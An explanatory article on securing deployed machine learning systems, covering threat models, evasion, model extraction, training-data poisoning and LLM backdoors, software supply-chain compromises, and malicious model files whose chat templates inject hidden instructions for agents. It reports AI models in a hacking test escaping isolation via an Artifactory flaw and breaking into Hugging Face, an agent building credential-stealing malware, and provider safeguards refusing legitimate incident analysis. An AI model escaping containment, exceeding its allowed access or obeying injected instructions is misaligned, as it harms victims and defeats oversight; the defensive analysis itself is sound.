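# Defending deployed machine learning systems: securing the pipeline, adversarial training and varying the model

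## What is being defended and from whom

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. A machine learning classifier learns its rule for doing so from examples, whereas in older software an engineer wrote the rule. Banks use classifiers to flag fraudulent payments, email providers to filter spam, and security companies to detect malware (malicious software such as viruses and ransomware). In each case, somebody profits when the classifier is wrong and will try to make it wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

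These attacks exploit the fact that the system learned its behaviour from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an AI system is also open to ordinary cyberattacks on the platform that runs it. They also warn that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give, under stated conditions, for some of their algorithms. Defenders mostly adopt a measure because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

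### One file, from training data to verdict

A company that sells malware protection, for example, might have a large collection of files, each labeled "malicious" or "benign". It uses them to train a classifier, a model that assigns a file to one of those two classes. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters until the model's verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. The model works on features, which are measurements of a file such as the system functions a program calls or the number of times a keyword occurs. The company serves the classifier online, where customers upload a file and receive a verdict, and also ships a copy inside a product that runs on customers' own machines.

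When a customer downloads an invoice, the product extracts the file's features, computes a score and compares the score with a threshold. This use of a trained model on a new input is called inference. The decision boundary separates the inputs that the model labels malicious from those it labels benign. If the company moves the boundary to catch more malware, it will also raise the false positive rate, the share of harmless files that the product wrongly flags, and customers tolerate very few of these errors.

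An attacker can intervene at almost every one of these steps, starting well before the invoice exists. The company needs fresh malware to train on and takes some of it from sharing platforms where anyone can upload files. Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Here, someone might upload files that teach the model to treat a certain harmless-looking string as a sign of good software. The attacker does not need to control the labels. In the malware case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers submit the files, while antivirus signatures or some other outside method supplies the labels.

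Attackers can also target the rest of the pipeline that produces and runs the model, which includes data, code, training, stored model files, serving and updates. Someone who can alter a software library or replace a model file doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

Once a model is in use, an attacker can alter an input to make the model misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and using one against a deployed model is called an evasion attack. For example, an attacker can add harmless content to ransomware until the model classifies it as benign.

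An attacker can also use the verdicts for model extraction, which means building an exact or approximate copy of a model from its answers to queries. An outsider could submit thousands of files to the company's online service, record the verdicts and train a model on them. The attacker can then use this model as a surrogate model, an approximation of the target, to prepare malware offline without the company noticing. A file that gets past the surrogate will often get past the company's classifier as well. This is an example of transfer, the success of an adversarial example made for one model against another.

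After the model classifies customers' files, the company uses them to retrain it. Retraining keeps the model current, but it also gives a patient attacker repeated chances to shift the decision boundary a little at a time, which is harder to notice than one large change.

Defences do not correspond one to one with these steps, because a measure applied in one phase of the life cycle may counter an attack in another. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues found this in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, where they sorted published defences by the phase in which a defender applies them. For instance, having several models vote on each verdict could hinder copying, and possibly evasion and poisoning too. They surveyed the literature and did not test the defences, so their classification suggests where a measure might help but is not evidence that it does.

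Security staff use "endpoint" for a machine at the edge of a network, and "endpoint security" for the software that protects it. Software engineers use "endpoint" for an address to which programs send requests, so a "model endpoint" is where a model answers queries. The malware company has both, so a plan to "secure the endpoint" could mean encrypting a file on a laptop or limiting the number of requests per hour. From here on, a *device* is a laptop, phone, server or sensor on which someone builds or runs a model, and a *serving interface* is the network address or program call through which users send inputs and receive answers.

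### From spam filters to gradient attacks

Attacks on classifiers predate the current interest in neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer disguises messages at the lowest cost and the filter's designer plans for the disguise. They assumed the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering a linear classifier, one that adds up a weight for each feature. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), introduced a taxonomy that the field still builds on. It classifies attacks by whether they influence training or only probe the finished model, whether they let an intrusion through or cause enough errors to make the system unusable, and whether they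 seek one particular error or any error. For some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, recount that Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy had got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear classifier. That same year the two joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues in writing *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which used the gradient, the direction in which a model's score changes fastest, to evade non-linear classifiers as well. Working independently on images, Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and observed that the examples also fooled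 networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

In a PDF experiment close to the running example, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious and 500 benign files, trained on a random half and tested on the other half, repeating this for five splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. When the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of benign files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier.

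An attacker who had never seen the target model evaded it only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge, after training a surrogate on just 100 files labelled with the target's verdicts. The setting favoured this attacker, who knew the features and the type of classifier and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data. A commercial detector with thousands of undisclosed features would be harder to imitate. Still, the result suggests that keeping a model's parameters secret is a weak defence on its own.

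### How to write a threat model

The 0.025% figure was accurate but misleading, because the attack behind it suited linear classifiers. Biggio and Roli argue that a defender learns nothing useful about how a system would resist a stronger attack aimed at it by testing it against an attack aimed at something else. The remedy is to write a threat model in advance, which states which attacker the system has to withstand and what that attacker wants, knows and can do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a full-access examination of deployed systems with millions of users, and makes the threat model the first step in securing any system.

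A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. Most malware authors want their file to pass as benign while the security product otherwise works normally. Another attacker might want to cause so many false alarms that customers switch the product off. A third might want to steal the model itself. An attacker who can use any file that gets through also has a much easier task than one who must get a particular file through.

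Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture, parameters and, in a proper evaluation, the defences. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do lets defenders measure the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker has the parameters but not the training data. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks a system knowing nothing about it. Someone attacking a malware detector knows roughly what data the company trained it on, and has to find out what kind of features it uses, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that runs each program and observes its behaviour.

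Malware differs most from the image problems that dominate the research literature in how the attacker may change the input. For images, the threat model usually sets a perturbation budget, often written ε, which is the largest change allowed and is small enough that a person would not notice it. A malware author can add as much as they like to a file, however noticeable, as long as it still runs and does its damage. A sensible attacker also won't stop just past the decision boundary, where a small adjustment of the threshold would catch the file again, but will keep going until the model confidently classifies the file as benign.

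Evtimov and colleagues argue that most relevant attackers do not use small perturbations, so defences against such perturbations give no guarantee against the most likely attacks. A field study cited by Vassilev and colleagues is consistent with this. Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running any optimisation.

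A threat model should also specify how many queries an attacker can make. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That is few for a service that handles millions of files a day, but many for a single new account. Even the testers in Evtimov's team, who knew the software and models thoroughly, seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They conclude that a system should stop answering early when it receives several wrong inputs in a row.

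The last entry is the cost of getting caught, which belongs with the attacker's other costs. Dalvi and colleagues wrote the spammer's decision as an inequality that carries over to malware. The attacker changes a file *x* into *x′* only if

*W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*,

where *W* is the cost of the changes and Δ*U* is what the attacker gains when the classifier passes the malicious file instead of flagging it. A closed account or a wasted month of work adds to the left-hand side. A defence can therefore be worth having even if a determined attacker could get round it, provided that it pushes the cost above the gain.

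### Two attackers for the malware classifier

The company's two ways of delivering the model expose it to two rather different people.

| | Criminal who buys the product | Outsider who can only query |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one piece of ransomware past the product on as many devices as possible | Get a file past the online service, or copy the model |
| Knowledge | Grey-box, close to white-box: can extract the model from the installed copy, but lacks the training data | Black-box: knows the task and can guess at the features |
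| Permitted changes | Anything that leaves the ransomware working | The same for evasion; any file at all for copying |
| Queries | Unlimited, offline and out of the company's sight | As many as the serving interface allows |
| Cost of getting caught | Close to nothing during preparation; after release, the company can update the model | Loss of the account, and the company keeps the submitted files |

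Measures that depend on watching queries are useless against the buyer, because the company never sees the buyer's queries. Encrypting the model file on the device may delay an attack. The company can also make the model harder to fool through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated as it proceeds), test it with simulated attacks that assume full knowledge of it, and ship updates quickly. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that anyone with access to a public classifier can check that an attack will get past every deployment of it. Researchers have since found a universal evasion attack on the malware detector of the security company Cylance, meaning a modification that works on many files. The main reason to consider giving customers different models is that an attack tested on one copy would otherwise work on all of them.

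The outsider is easier to hinder. The defender can limit the number of queries, return a verdict without a score, and close accounts whose queries look like probing. Drawing a model at random for each query may also make the answers harder to learn from. These measures don't rule out the attack, and researchers have evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training their own model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real system. Adversarial training helps here too, since the outsider also has to find a file that the model gets wrong.

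The second threat model is less realistic if a licence is cheap and the copy on the device is the same model that answers online, because an attacker then has little reason to remain an outsider. Strict limits on the serving interface add little protection in that case. They are more useful when the online model differs from the shipped one or when the shipped copy is very hard to read. The company should check whether either condition holds before it spends money on limiting the interface or protecting the shipped copy.

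Both threat models also assume that the classifier is the one the company meant to build. An attacker who can reach the training data, the code or the stored model file can plant a weakness instead of searching for one.

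## Securing the data, code and model files before deployment

The malware company builds its classifier partly from files that strangers uploaded, software packages that volunteers wrote and perhaps a model that another organisation trained. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the training environment a high-value target because it brings outside software and models together with valuable assets such as the training data. The NCSC developed its principles by planning attacks on a generic machine learning workflow. It favours practical measures because many defences in the research literature may be imperfect or untested outside research.

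### Who could have changed the training data

The company can record each training file's source, the account that supplied it, the date it arrived, how it was labeled, and a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents). Few people and programs need permission to change the collection, and a log should show every change they make.

Labels need similar care because whoever assigns them directly influences the model. The NCSC suggests having several people label each item, flagging any disagreement, and auditing random samples of labels in purchased datasets. It also treats labellers as possible insider threats. Where vetting them isn't feasible, the company can split the dataset so that no labeller has access to a large part of it.

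These checks catch wrong labels, but some poisoning uses correct ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls an attack "clean label" if a person inspecting the poisoned data would find the labels correct. An attack that teaches the malware classifier to trust a harmless-looking string is clean label if every program the attackers upload with that string is benign. The result is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it because the test files don't contain the trigger.

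Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grow. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

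The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

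Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what the malware company might do, which is to fine-tune (train further) an existing model on its own data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly available language model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

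The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to measure during training, but more complicated behaviours may need more poison. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. All the models were language models, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate for a malware classifier. For other kinds of model too, though, collecting more clean data may not force an attacker to add proportionally more poison.

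Many data checks work with percentages or samples, so they can miss a small number of poisoned files. Suppose a company trains on 10 million files and an attacker has contributed 250 of them. An analyst who draws 1,000 files at random has about a 2.5% chance of drawing at least one poisoned file, and would need to draw about 120,000 for a 95% chance. The analyst would also have to recognise the poisoned file, which is hard when its content is harmless and its label is correct.

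Checking by source is more promising. If one new account uploads 250 benign files that share a rare string, they stand out among that account's uploads even though they disappear in the full collection. An attacker can spread the files over many accounts, so the company should also limit how much unproven sources contribute in total. The company can also collect benign files directly from software publishers it knows and use the open sharing platforms only for malware. That would block the harmless-string attack, though someone could still cause false alarms by uploading malware that contains a string from a popular legitimate program.

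Defenders can also try to find poisoned items or remove their effect, for example by clustering the data or trying to reconstruct the trigger. The NCSC recommends these techniques only as a last resort, when a project has to use untrusted data, because most of the testing has been academic. Souly and colleagues see some grounds for optimism because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

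### Pinning packages, and what happened to LiteLLM

A training script usually depends on dozens of software packages, many of which depend on others. They all run with the script's permissions, so a malicious package can read the training data, alter the model or send the company's passwords to an attacker.

LiteLLM is a popular open-source package for calling more than 100 language model services through a single interface. On 21 October 2026 its release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). Singh's *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) explains that the code ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used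 LiteLLM after installing it. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads and reports that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

Pinning package versions would have protected most users. A team that pins its packages records the exact version of each one, including its dependencies, and installs only those versions. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an account from the Korean PyTorch community, the people exposed through PyPI were those who installed LiteLLM during those two hours without pinning its version. The malware also reached people who ran LiteLLM's ready-made container images under labels that move to newer versions, such as "latest".

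Teams can add a hash to each pin, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed since they chose it. This doesn't help if the file was already malicious. Anyone who updated the pin to 1.107.0 that morning would have recorded the malicious file's hash. A rule against adopting releases less than a few days old would have avoided this one, but such a rule also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions for them.

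Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the project's account of how the attacker got in. In May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key for an internal tool that runs AI agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token for GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The token belonged to the organisation's owner and had all the owner's permissions, although the tool only needed to propose code changes.

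With that token, the attacker obtained tokens from two engineers, overrode the protections on the release repository and made the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The team had relaxed this rule that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it.

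Revoking the key in May would have closed off this route, and a token that could only propose changes would have contained the damage. The attacker could have got around the physical device because, as Wang points out, the owner's token was powerful enough to remove the approval rule, but that would have been a more conspicuous change. Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM once that year, in March, and the project had responded by moving its releases into a separate repository. The attacker at first failed to get a change to that repository approved, and had to use the owner's token to push it through.

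The malware company publishes software too, so it should likewise check which credentials can change what its customers receive and whether any of them can switch off the approval step.

### Why a model file can run code

Many teams start with a model someone else trained. The company might, for example, fine-tune a public model to read suspicious scripts or run a language model locally to help its analysts. Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing such models. Several common formats and settings let a downloaded model run code, though the download may look like harmless data because a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set by training.

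Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to save models in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading a file from an untrusted source can run malicious code.

Some models need Python code that the standard software doesn't include, so their publishers put it in the repository next to the weights. Users of Hugging Face's transformers library allow it to run that code by setting the `trust_remote_code` option, and the code runs before the library reads any weights.

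On 24 November 2026, an attacker put malicious code in both the Python files and two pickle files of a Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings of JFrog, the security company that discovered the campaign. JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the repository's fake language model, which was really a credential stealer. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets, including an API key and a database password. Five hours later, the same account posted another model with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanning gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

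A user who left `trust_remote_code` off would have been safe from the Python files. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions load only weights by default, which blocks the malicious pickles. The malware was meant to upload stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download models from the site but not upload to it. This restriction would have stopped the theft even on a machine where the malware had already run.

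A less obvious route is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model reads. Model files in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, include the template. The template language, Jinja2, can access ordinary Python functions. JFrog explains that a program that processes an untrusted template without a sandbox (a restricted environment) will run whatever code the template contains. Recent versions of llama-cpp-python are not affected, and neither is Ollama, a common program for running local models.

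A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding text to the conversation, because templates are designed to do that. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates. The user sees an ordinary chat, while the model also receives instructions from the template's author. Checks on the user's input and the model's output both miss this step, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most practitioners see little of the text their models receive.

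The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions to run. Its loader also rejects files with extra data after the last declared array, so nobody can append a program. But this protects only the one file. Chat templates for safetensors models come in a separate file and can be just as malicious, and the repository may still contain Python code that `trust_remote_code` would run. A poisoned model also remains poisoned in safetensors, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

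| What an attacker plants | When it takes effect | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | On loading | Safetensors, or PyTorch 2.6 or later at its default setting |
| Python files in the repository | On loading with `trust_remote_code` on | Leaving the option off, or reading the code and pinning that version |
| Code in a chat template | When software processes the template | A sandboxed template engine |
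| Hidden instructions in a chat template | When someone uses the model | Replacing the template with one the company has reviewed |
| A program after the weights in a GGUF file | When something extracts and starts it | Rebuilding the file without the extra bytes |
| A backdoor in the weights | When an input contains the trigger | No check of the file format; the company has to judge who trained the model and on what |

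If a model is available only as a pickle file, the company can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no network connection.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious templates and hidden programs. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims may be much lower than the 2,400 in the title.

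Two GGUF files from one account, Mir2k, ended with a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Software that runs these models never reads that part of the file, so the template made the model begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Loading the models was harmless in both cases. The attacks could do damage only if a user ran the command or an agent had permission to run commands by itself.

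Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert about the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Replacing the supplied template with a reviewed one would have disabled the attack in all five models. Pinning a model version would have helped only some users. Mir2k uploaded its models with clean templates and replaced them with harmful ones on 26 November, the day of the scan, so anyone who had pinned an earlier version kept a clean template, though a dormant trojan remained on the disk.

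Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it understates the risk. The attacks were in GGUF files, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the rate among those is about 22 per million. *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF models, found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about 130 per million. The difference may be partly due to timing and partly to what each researcher counted as malicious.

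The scan also covered only the files available at the time. Hugging Face had removed the ARTEX repositories two days earlier, so the count excludes them. A scan of templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's. Because the scan examined files without running the models, it could not detect a backdoor that a model had learned from poisoned data. A model with a clean scan may also contain malware stored in the least significant digits of its weights, a method Düzgün mentions from a 2021 research project called EvilModel.

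The malicious models had names that promised "uncensored" answers or help with hacking, and Mir2k had reserved 12 more repositories under the names of models that people were expecting. People don't pick repositories at random, so an employee who searches for such a model runs a much higher risk than the overall rate implies.

### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record prove

A copy of one timdedid model also appeared on Ollama's site. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that the site's staff identified the copy without downloading it. They compared the model's SHA-256 value on Ollama with the one in Düzgün's analysis, and the two matched.

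SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value, so a match shows that two files are identical. A match alone doesn't show whether the file is safe. In this case, it showed that the file was malware because the reference value came from malware. An attacker can evade a check against known malware hashes by changing one byte of the file.

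The company can check whether a model file has changed by comparing the file's hash with one it recorded earlier. This check is only as trustworthy as the place where the recorded hash is stored. If the hash and the file are on the same website, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems.

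A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a secret. The company holds a private key *k* and publishes a matching public key *K*. For a model file *m* with hash *H*(*m*), it computes a signature

*s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*m*)).

Anyone with *K* can then check whether *s* is a valid signature for *H*(*m*), but producing a valid *s* for a different file requires the private key *k*. The file and its signature can therefore pass through untrusted networks and websites. A valid signature proves that someone with access to *k* signed exactly this file, but not that this person meant well or knew what was in it.

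In the LiteLLM compromise, the project's real release system built and signed the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Signing protects against someone who swaps the file after release, but this attacker controlled what went into the file before it was signed.

A provenance record, which is a signed statement of how a file was made, can sometimes reveal this. It lists the source code, the training data, the build steps and the system that ran them, ideally with a hash for each input. The record helps only if it covers the right inputs and someone compares it with what they expect. The LiteLLM attacker left the official release system in place and changed where it fetched the package from. A record that listed only the release system would have looked normal, but one that also listed the repository of origin would have shown an unfamiliar address,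 unless the attacker could falsify the record too. A provenance record also doesn't show whether the inputs are safe. If the company trained on poisoned files, the record will still list them, and the company can use that list to find and retrain every affected model once it discovers the poison.

The malware company should sign everything that affects a verdict: the weights, the feature-extraction code and the threshold. An attacker who can raise the threshold far enough can get malware through without changing the model. The signature should also cover the version number, or someone could reinstall an old model with a valid signature and a known weakness. The training machines should not have access to the signing key. A person should approve each release on a separate device, and no single account should be able to turn off that requirement.

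Both the online service and the customers' product should then check the signature whenever they load a model, and keep the previous version running if the check fails. This protects customers from a forged update, but not from malware that already has administrator rights on the device, because such malware can replace the program that checks the signature.

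## Securing the machines and services that run the model

An intruder on the server that runs the malware classifier can copy the model file, which is faster and more exact than rebuilding the model from thousands of queries. An intruder who controls the server can also switch off the signature check and add an exception for one piece of ransomware. These attacks require no machine learning. The company has to protect the machines where its staff build the model, the servers that answer queries and, as far as it can, the copies on customers' devices.

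### Developers' laptops and training machines

A developer's laptop usually holds credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) for the code, the training data and the cloud account. Malicious packages and model files are often designed to steal them.

Device monitoring software records which programs start on a machine, which files they open and which addresses they contact. It alerts staff when something looks wrong, such as a training script that starts reading cloud credentials. Monitoring rarely prevents the first step of an intrusion, but it can shorten the time an intruder has to act.

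Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the permissions their task requires. A labelling tool only needs to read files and write labels, so it gets no access to stored models. People who do several jobs can have separate credentials for each. If an engineer trains models with one account and approves releases with another, a thief who steals the training credentials can't use them to release anything. Credentials that expire after an hour also prevent a thief from using one found in an old log.

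Network isolation limits which machines can reach each other. The malware company needs it more than most because its feature extractor constantly parses hostile files, and a flaw in the parser could let one of them take over the machine. The company should run the extractor on a disposable worker that can fetch one file and return its features, with no route to the training data or the model.

### How an AI agent broke into Hugging Face

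In July 2026, an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face through a worker that processed uploaded files. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in dataset processing. One was a loader that could run code supplied from outside, and the other was a dataset configuration that could inject code into a template. After running code on the worker, the attacker gained control of the underlying machine and collected credentials for cloud services and clusters (groups of machines that work together). The attacker used these credentials to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

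The attacker accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and checked that its container images and published packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the attacker had accessed customers' or partners' data when it published the disclosure on 16 July.

An AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. A replay later published by Hugging Face shows 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, with a spike on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI has since reported that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in an isolated environment with some safeguards disabled, and the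 models broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test.

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server for storing and distributing software packages. They had used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it and caused an outage in early July. The malware company should watch for the same weakness wherever it runs live malware in isolation, because any server that machines on both sides of the barrier can reach is a possible way out. It should also have its security team investigate any unexplained outage on such a server.

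Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that sorts security alerts with a language model and looks for connections between them. Its staff then had AI agents analyse the attacker's log, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines instead. An anti-malware company would probably run into the same problem, so it should have such a model ready before an incident.

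Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the two code paths, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

Closing the code paths stops this attack, but a company that processes strangers' files can't expect to find every such flaw in advance. The damage depended on what the worker could reach. If it had held no useful credentials and had no route to other clusters, the attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to go further.

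### The servers that answer queries

The online service depends on inference software, which loads a model, receives requests and returns answers. Few companies write their own. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is a popular open-source example that runs models from all the major frameworks, so it could serve a malware classifier as well as a language model.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that could have let an attacker without an account take over a Triton server. A certain kind of request produced an error message that included the name of a private area of memory. Triton also let clients choose a memory area for their inputs and outputs, and didn't check whether it was private. An attacker could submit the leaked name to read and change the server's internal data, and Wiz saw several ways to get from there to full control. The attacker could then steal the models,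 intercept customers' data or alter the models' answers.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025 and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, so Triton's users had no patch for 81 days. A server that accepted requests only from the company's own web application would have been much harder to attack, provided that the application passed on only a file's features.

An error message was also the first step in an attack on vLLM, a widely used server for language models. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that vLLM's response to an invalid image revealed one of these addresses. This cut the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. Together with a flaw in a video decoder, the leak allowed an attacker to run code without logging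 in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. The malware company should return a generic error to clients and keep the details in its logs.

Operators have to install patches quickly. The security company Sysdig set up a decoy server running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy, a less common program for serving language models. The flaw let users make the server fetch any web address, including internal ones. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, although nobody had published a working exploit. LMDeploy's own repository had carried a notice since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. The evidence is one attacker on one decoy, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. Even so, a company that patches once a month would have been too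 late, counting from either notice.

In eight minutes, the attacker tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials, looked for databases and tested an administrative function that required no login by default. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers contact only the storage that holds their models and the system that collects their logs. It also recommends setting Amazon's credential service to require a token that an attacker can't request through this kind of flaw.

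Sometimes a known flaw has no patch. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported such a case in October 2026 in LMCache, a program that helps language model servers reuse earlier work. Attackers could exploit the flaw only if the program's server listened on an address that other machines could reach, so network isolation was the available defence.

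Limits on outbound connections also make it harder to steal the model, but they should depend on the destination and not just the amount of data. A malware classifier can be too small to set off an alarm for unusually large transfers. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a commercial one that turned 7,000 features into 256 values, then another 256, then a single score. That takes about 1.86 million weights, or roughly 7 megabytes at four bytes each.

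Authentication keeps out people without an account and lets the company connect each request to a customer. It doesn't stop an attacker who signs up or steals a customer's key. Administrative functions need their own login and should be unreachable from the internet. For each request, the log should record the account, the time, the model version and the model's output. The server should send these entries to another machine where it can add records but not delete them, so that an intruder on the server can't erase the evidence.

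### What encryption and secure enclaves protect

Encryption at rest means storing the model in encrypted form. It protects the model from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup but doesn't have the key. It does little against an intruder on a running server, because the server has to decrypt the model to use it.

A secure enclave protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts part of the computer's memory and blocks all software outside the enclave, including the operating system, from accessing it. Running programs this way is called confidential computing. The malware company could use it to run its classifier on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider's staff read the model.

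Before it sends the decryption key for the model, the company needs to know what is running inside the enclave. It sends a fresh random number *n*, and the processor returns a signed report

*r* = Sign(*c*, (*H*(*s*), *n*, *p*)),

where *c* is a private key built into the processor, *H*(*s*) is the hash of the software in the enclave and *p* is a public key that the enclave has just created. The company checks the signature, confirms that *n* is the number it sent and looks up *H*(*s*) in its list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key with *p*, so that only this enclave can read it. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

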